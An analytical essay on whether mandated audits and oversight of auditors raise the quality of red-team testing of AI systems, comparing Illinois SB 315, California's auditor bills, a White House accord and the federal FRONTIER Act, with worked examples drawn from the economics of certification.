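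## Do audit laws and oversight of testers raise quality?

Gujarat's audit requirement produced many false reports until researchers changed the auditors' incentives. American lawmakers are writing audit requirements for AI companies. A mandate makes some companies buy audits they never wanted. These companies only need a document that satisfies the law, so they have a reason to look for the cheapest or most lenient auditor. But lawmakers can also set standards for auditors and have someone inspect their work, which should improve the worst audits.

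In an invented example that shows both effects, 20 companies buy a red-team test voluntarily, and 15 of them want a thorough one. A new law then makes another 80 companies buy a test, but only 10 want a thorough one. As before, half of all systems have a serious flaw, which a thorough search finds 80% of the time and a shallow search 20%. In the table's last row, inspectors force shallow testers to improve until they find the flaw 50% of the time.

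| Rules | Tests | Serious flaws found, on average | Chance of a flaw behind a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 20 | 6.5 | 26% |
| Mandate only | 100 | 17.5 | 39% |
| Mandate with inspected testers | 100 | 28.8 | 30% |

The mandate alone nearly triples the number of flaws found, but it makes every clean report less trustworthy, including those of the 15 careful companies. Those companies might then stop paying for thorough tests that earn them no extra trust. Even if all 15 switched to shallow tests, the 100 tests would find 13 flaws, twice as many as before the law. A mandate can therefore make systems safer but reports less reliable, which may leave an insurer that relies on the reports worse off.

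### What the new rules require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. This requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the act the first American law to mandate outside audits of large AI developers. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the requirement to audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

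In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that provide for certifying AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire them. The first, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A California Legislature analysis shows that a 2025 version of AB 1405 covered only audits required by state law.

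The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary promise by Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The signatories will meet to agree on standards themselves.

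The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed, would combine mandatory audits with government licences for some of the auditors. The table compares the four. Its entries for the accord rely on the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | White House accord | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
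|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Large developers, yearly | Nobody | Six signatories, by promise | Large developers yearly; the largest need a licensed verifier's report every six months |
| Independence | No financial interest in either direction | Free from the client's control | "Independent", undefined | Same as Illinois for yearly audits; verifiers must be independent of the AI industry |
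| Payment | Not conditional on results | Market rates, not conditional on results | No terms | Not conditional on results for yearly audits; regulations to cover verifiers' funding |
| Competence | Demonstrated, with access to frontier-safety experts | Agency sets criteria | No terms | Government reviews verifiers' methods and staff |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary | No terms | No terms | Everything reasonably necessary |
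| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | None for audits; verifiers report yearly on their methods | Reports go to a board committee | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Penalty for a poor auditor | None | Loss of designation | None | Verifiers can lose their licence |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but signing it helps a developer show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. One exception is for developers that search for a suitable evaluator and fail to find one. This exception is reasonable when few firms can do the work, but a developer could use it to avoid outside testing by searching half-heartedly.

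### Checking promises and searching for flaws

Illinois requires each developer to publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside testers. An auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following that framework, rather than red-teaming the models itself. A developer that promises only "testing by external experts" could satisfy the auditor with a five-day test, while one that promises more could fail its audit after a better test that fell short of its promises.

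The audit could still improve red teaming indirectly. An auditor with access to unredacted records can ask for the tester's contract and logs, and find out whether the developer cut the test short. The audit report must also describe its methods, name the staff who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. Few of the voluntary reports in the *Audit Cards* survey included much of this information about testers.

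Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses its auditor and has a reason to want a lenient one. If the auditor finds that the developer broke its own framework, the developer must publish the finding, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result, but the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. Gujarat limited how long a firm could audit the same factory, but Illinois has no such limit, so an auditor can hope to keep a client indefinitely by being lenient.

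Another drawback of the payment rule is that an Illinois auditor could not accept a bonus for each serious flaw found, since the bonus would depend on the results. The law would not necessarily stop a developer from offering such a bonus to a separate red team, and it does not clearly rule out bonuses for accuracy like those in Gujarat.

The act does not define a "financial interest". Shares in the developer would surely count. It is less clear whether a tester that sells other services to the developer or uses its models for free would also have to decline the job. A strict reading would remove some conflicts of interest but could exclude several of the few organisations able to examine a frontier AI lab.

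California's law could create some demand for audits even though they are voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the developer had an audit under one of the state's standards, although this does not settle the case. A company could therefore buy an audit mainly for its legal defence. That defence should be weaker if the claimant can show that the audit was shallow, so the law's effect on quality depends on how closely courts examine the auditor's work.

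According to a California State Assembly committee paper, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The final law does not have these two levels. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

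### A licence that the tester can lose

The FRONTIER Act would place its strictest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed verifier would judge whether such a developer's safeguards were adequate, not just whether it kept its promises. The verifier would have to disclose any important limit on its access and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad one.

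The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The government could also order another assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings.

Suppose a licence is worth $10 million in future profit and a shallow assessment saves the verifier $100,000. The threat of losing the licence deters skimping if at least one shallow assessment in 100 leads to revocation. If the government revoked licences only after a disaster, the rate might be far lower. But if it repeated one assessment in ten and caught half of the shallow ones it repeated, the verifier would expect to lose $500,000 by skimping. These invented figures suggest that the power to order repeat assessments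 would matter more than the size of the penalty.

Revocation could be hard to enforce. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and experts could disagree for years about whether they do. With only a few licensed verifiers, the government might also hesitate to close one.

The bill would also largely protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to foresee, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A cap on damages would have protected small firms while still making them pay for careless work. Without liability, a verifier's main reasons to be thorough would be its licence and its reputation.

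Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of licensing, argues that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods if the government can remove those whose work fails. Competition should help when developers want good testing or the government often repeats assessments. Otherwise verifiers could compete by being lenient, as New York's vehicle inspectors did.

The bill's future is uncertain. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, and on 1 December *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said it was still unclear what shape AI policy would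 take. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

If the federal bill passes, developers might never undergo an audit under the Illinois law as it now stands. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would set a uniform national standard for audits and reporting, to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

### Who inspects the auditors

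An auditor's certificate is also a credence good, because the retailer that can't judge a red team's search usually can't judge whether an auditor examined it carefully either. Adding another inspector raises the same problem, but it can still help if that inspector doesn't depend on the developer for work and sees many audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose such an inspector for frontier AI, an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The inspector would be a nonprofit whose standards need final government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audit quality.

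Brundage and colleagues also want to make it harder to shop for an auditor. They propose standard contract terms, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They think it is urgent to find payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients. They also propose tiered accreditation with specialist endorsements, so a firm that understands biological risks would not automatically qualify to judge cybersecurity.

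They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more non-public information and requires them to rely less on the company's own statements. They also look at risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
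- **Level 3** would have auditors take still less for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and is also not yet feasible.

An insurer would learn more from the levels than from a pass or fail, because a clean audit at the lowest level would come with a plain warning that the auditor had taken much of the company's information on trust. The levels would show which auditors had enough access to find a problem, but inspectors would still have to check which of them had looked for one.

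The most direct way to check the quality of an audit is for a second auditor to repeat part of it. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible, which would make this easier. The Illinois law may make it harder, because it lets a developer protect secrets by stopping the auditor from taking notes or from copying or keeping documents. A second auditor might then receive a signed conclusion without the evidence behind it. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar restrictions on yearly audits, but it would require licensed verifiers to keep their supporting material for at least five years.

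### Why a certificate may reveal little

Even an honest certifier may prefer to reveal very little. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier without competitors can sometimes earn the most by certifying everyone who pays. In the earlier example, four testers' engagements are worth $200,000, $120,000, $80,000 and $40,000 to buyers, ignoring the testers' costs. If all four buy a certificate that carries no information about quality, buyers pay certified testers the average, $110,000, and assume that any tester without a certificate is the worst, worth $40,000.

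Each tester will therefore pay up to $70,000 for the certificate, and the certifier collects $280,000. If the certifier instead revealed each tester's exact quality, it could collect at most $120,000, for instance by charging the best three $40,000 each. The worst tester would have no reason to pay for proof that it was the worst. Testers buy the $70,000 certificate only because not having it would look bad, and buyers learn nothing from it.

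The result depends on the certifier's power to set both its fee and how much it reveals. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal much more, though competition can also encourage leniency, as it has in credit ratings. California's agency has no shareholders, so it has less reason to sell uninformative certificates. But its designation will still be a yes-or-no status, so buyers will learn from it that a tester met the criteria but not how far the tester exceeded them.

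A certificate can fail to raise quality even when it is informative and true. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint without peer review, models two AI providers that each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality model. The better model makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more. A provider that chooses it can buy a truthful certificate, which only some users can interpret. Under some conditions, called a "quality trap", both providers choose low quality even though society would be better off if one chose high quality.

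The paper is about AI providers, but a similar problem could affect testers. Suppose a thorough tester has 20 potential buyers and a truthful certificate costs it $400,000 a year. Buyers who understand the certificate will pay up to $200,000 for a job that costs the tester $120,000, leaving up to $80,000 each towards the certificate. The others will pay only $40,000, the same as they would pay an uncertified tester. Even a truthful certificate is therefore worth buying only if at least five of the 20 buyers understand it.

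In the preprint's model, standardised certificates help by increasing the share of users who can recognise quality, minimum standards act directly but bluntly, and liability makes low quality less attractive to the provider. These policies are therefore not interchangeable. The model is simple and theoretical, so it can't show which policy would work best for red teaming. But it suggests that a long redacted audit report on a developer's website will do little for quality if almost none of the developer's customers can interpret it.

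### Data that could settle the question

The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, so nobody yet knows whether mandated AI audits will be better or worse than voluntary ones. The White House accord may allow a useful comparison, because its signatories have promised outside assessments and several of them will probably fall under the Illinois law later. Researchers could compare the same company's assessments before and after the mandate if someone starts collecting the data in 2027.

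For each audit, a study would need to record the auditor's hours and fee, the access it requested and was refused, the problems it found, the fixes that followed, and whether the company changed auditors after an unfavourable report. If companies replaced strict auditors more often once audits became compulsory, that would suggest they wanted leniency. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because models and testing methods will change between 2027 and 2028.

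Comparing the same audit firm's voluntary and mandated jobs in the same year would avoid some of that problem. The Gujarat study made a similar comparison, using firms that worked under both systems. Developers just below the Illinois revenue threshold could provide another comparison, but there may be only one or two of them.

The main difficulty is the small number of developers. In the earlier calculation, detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of problems found took about 95 engagements in each group. If ten developers each buy one mandated audit a year, reaching 95 would take nearly a decade. Researchers could get an answer sooner by having a second team re-check individual claims. Twenty claims from each of ten audits would give 200 comparisons a year, though claims from the same audit would provide less information than independent ones.

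As in Gujarat, the re-checks would have to be random and unannounced. Published reports would be a poor substitute, because a report can meet every disclosure rule even if the audit missed half the problems.
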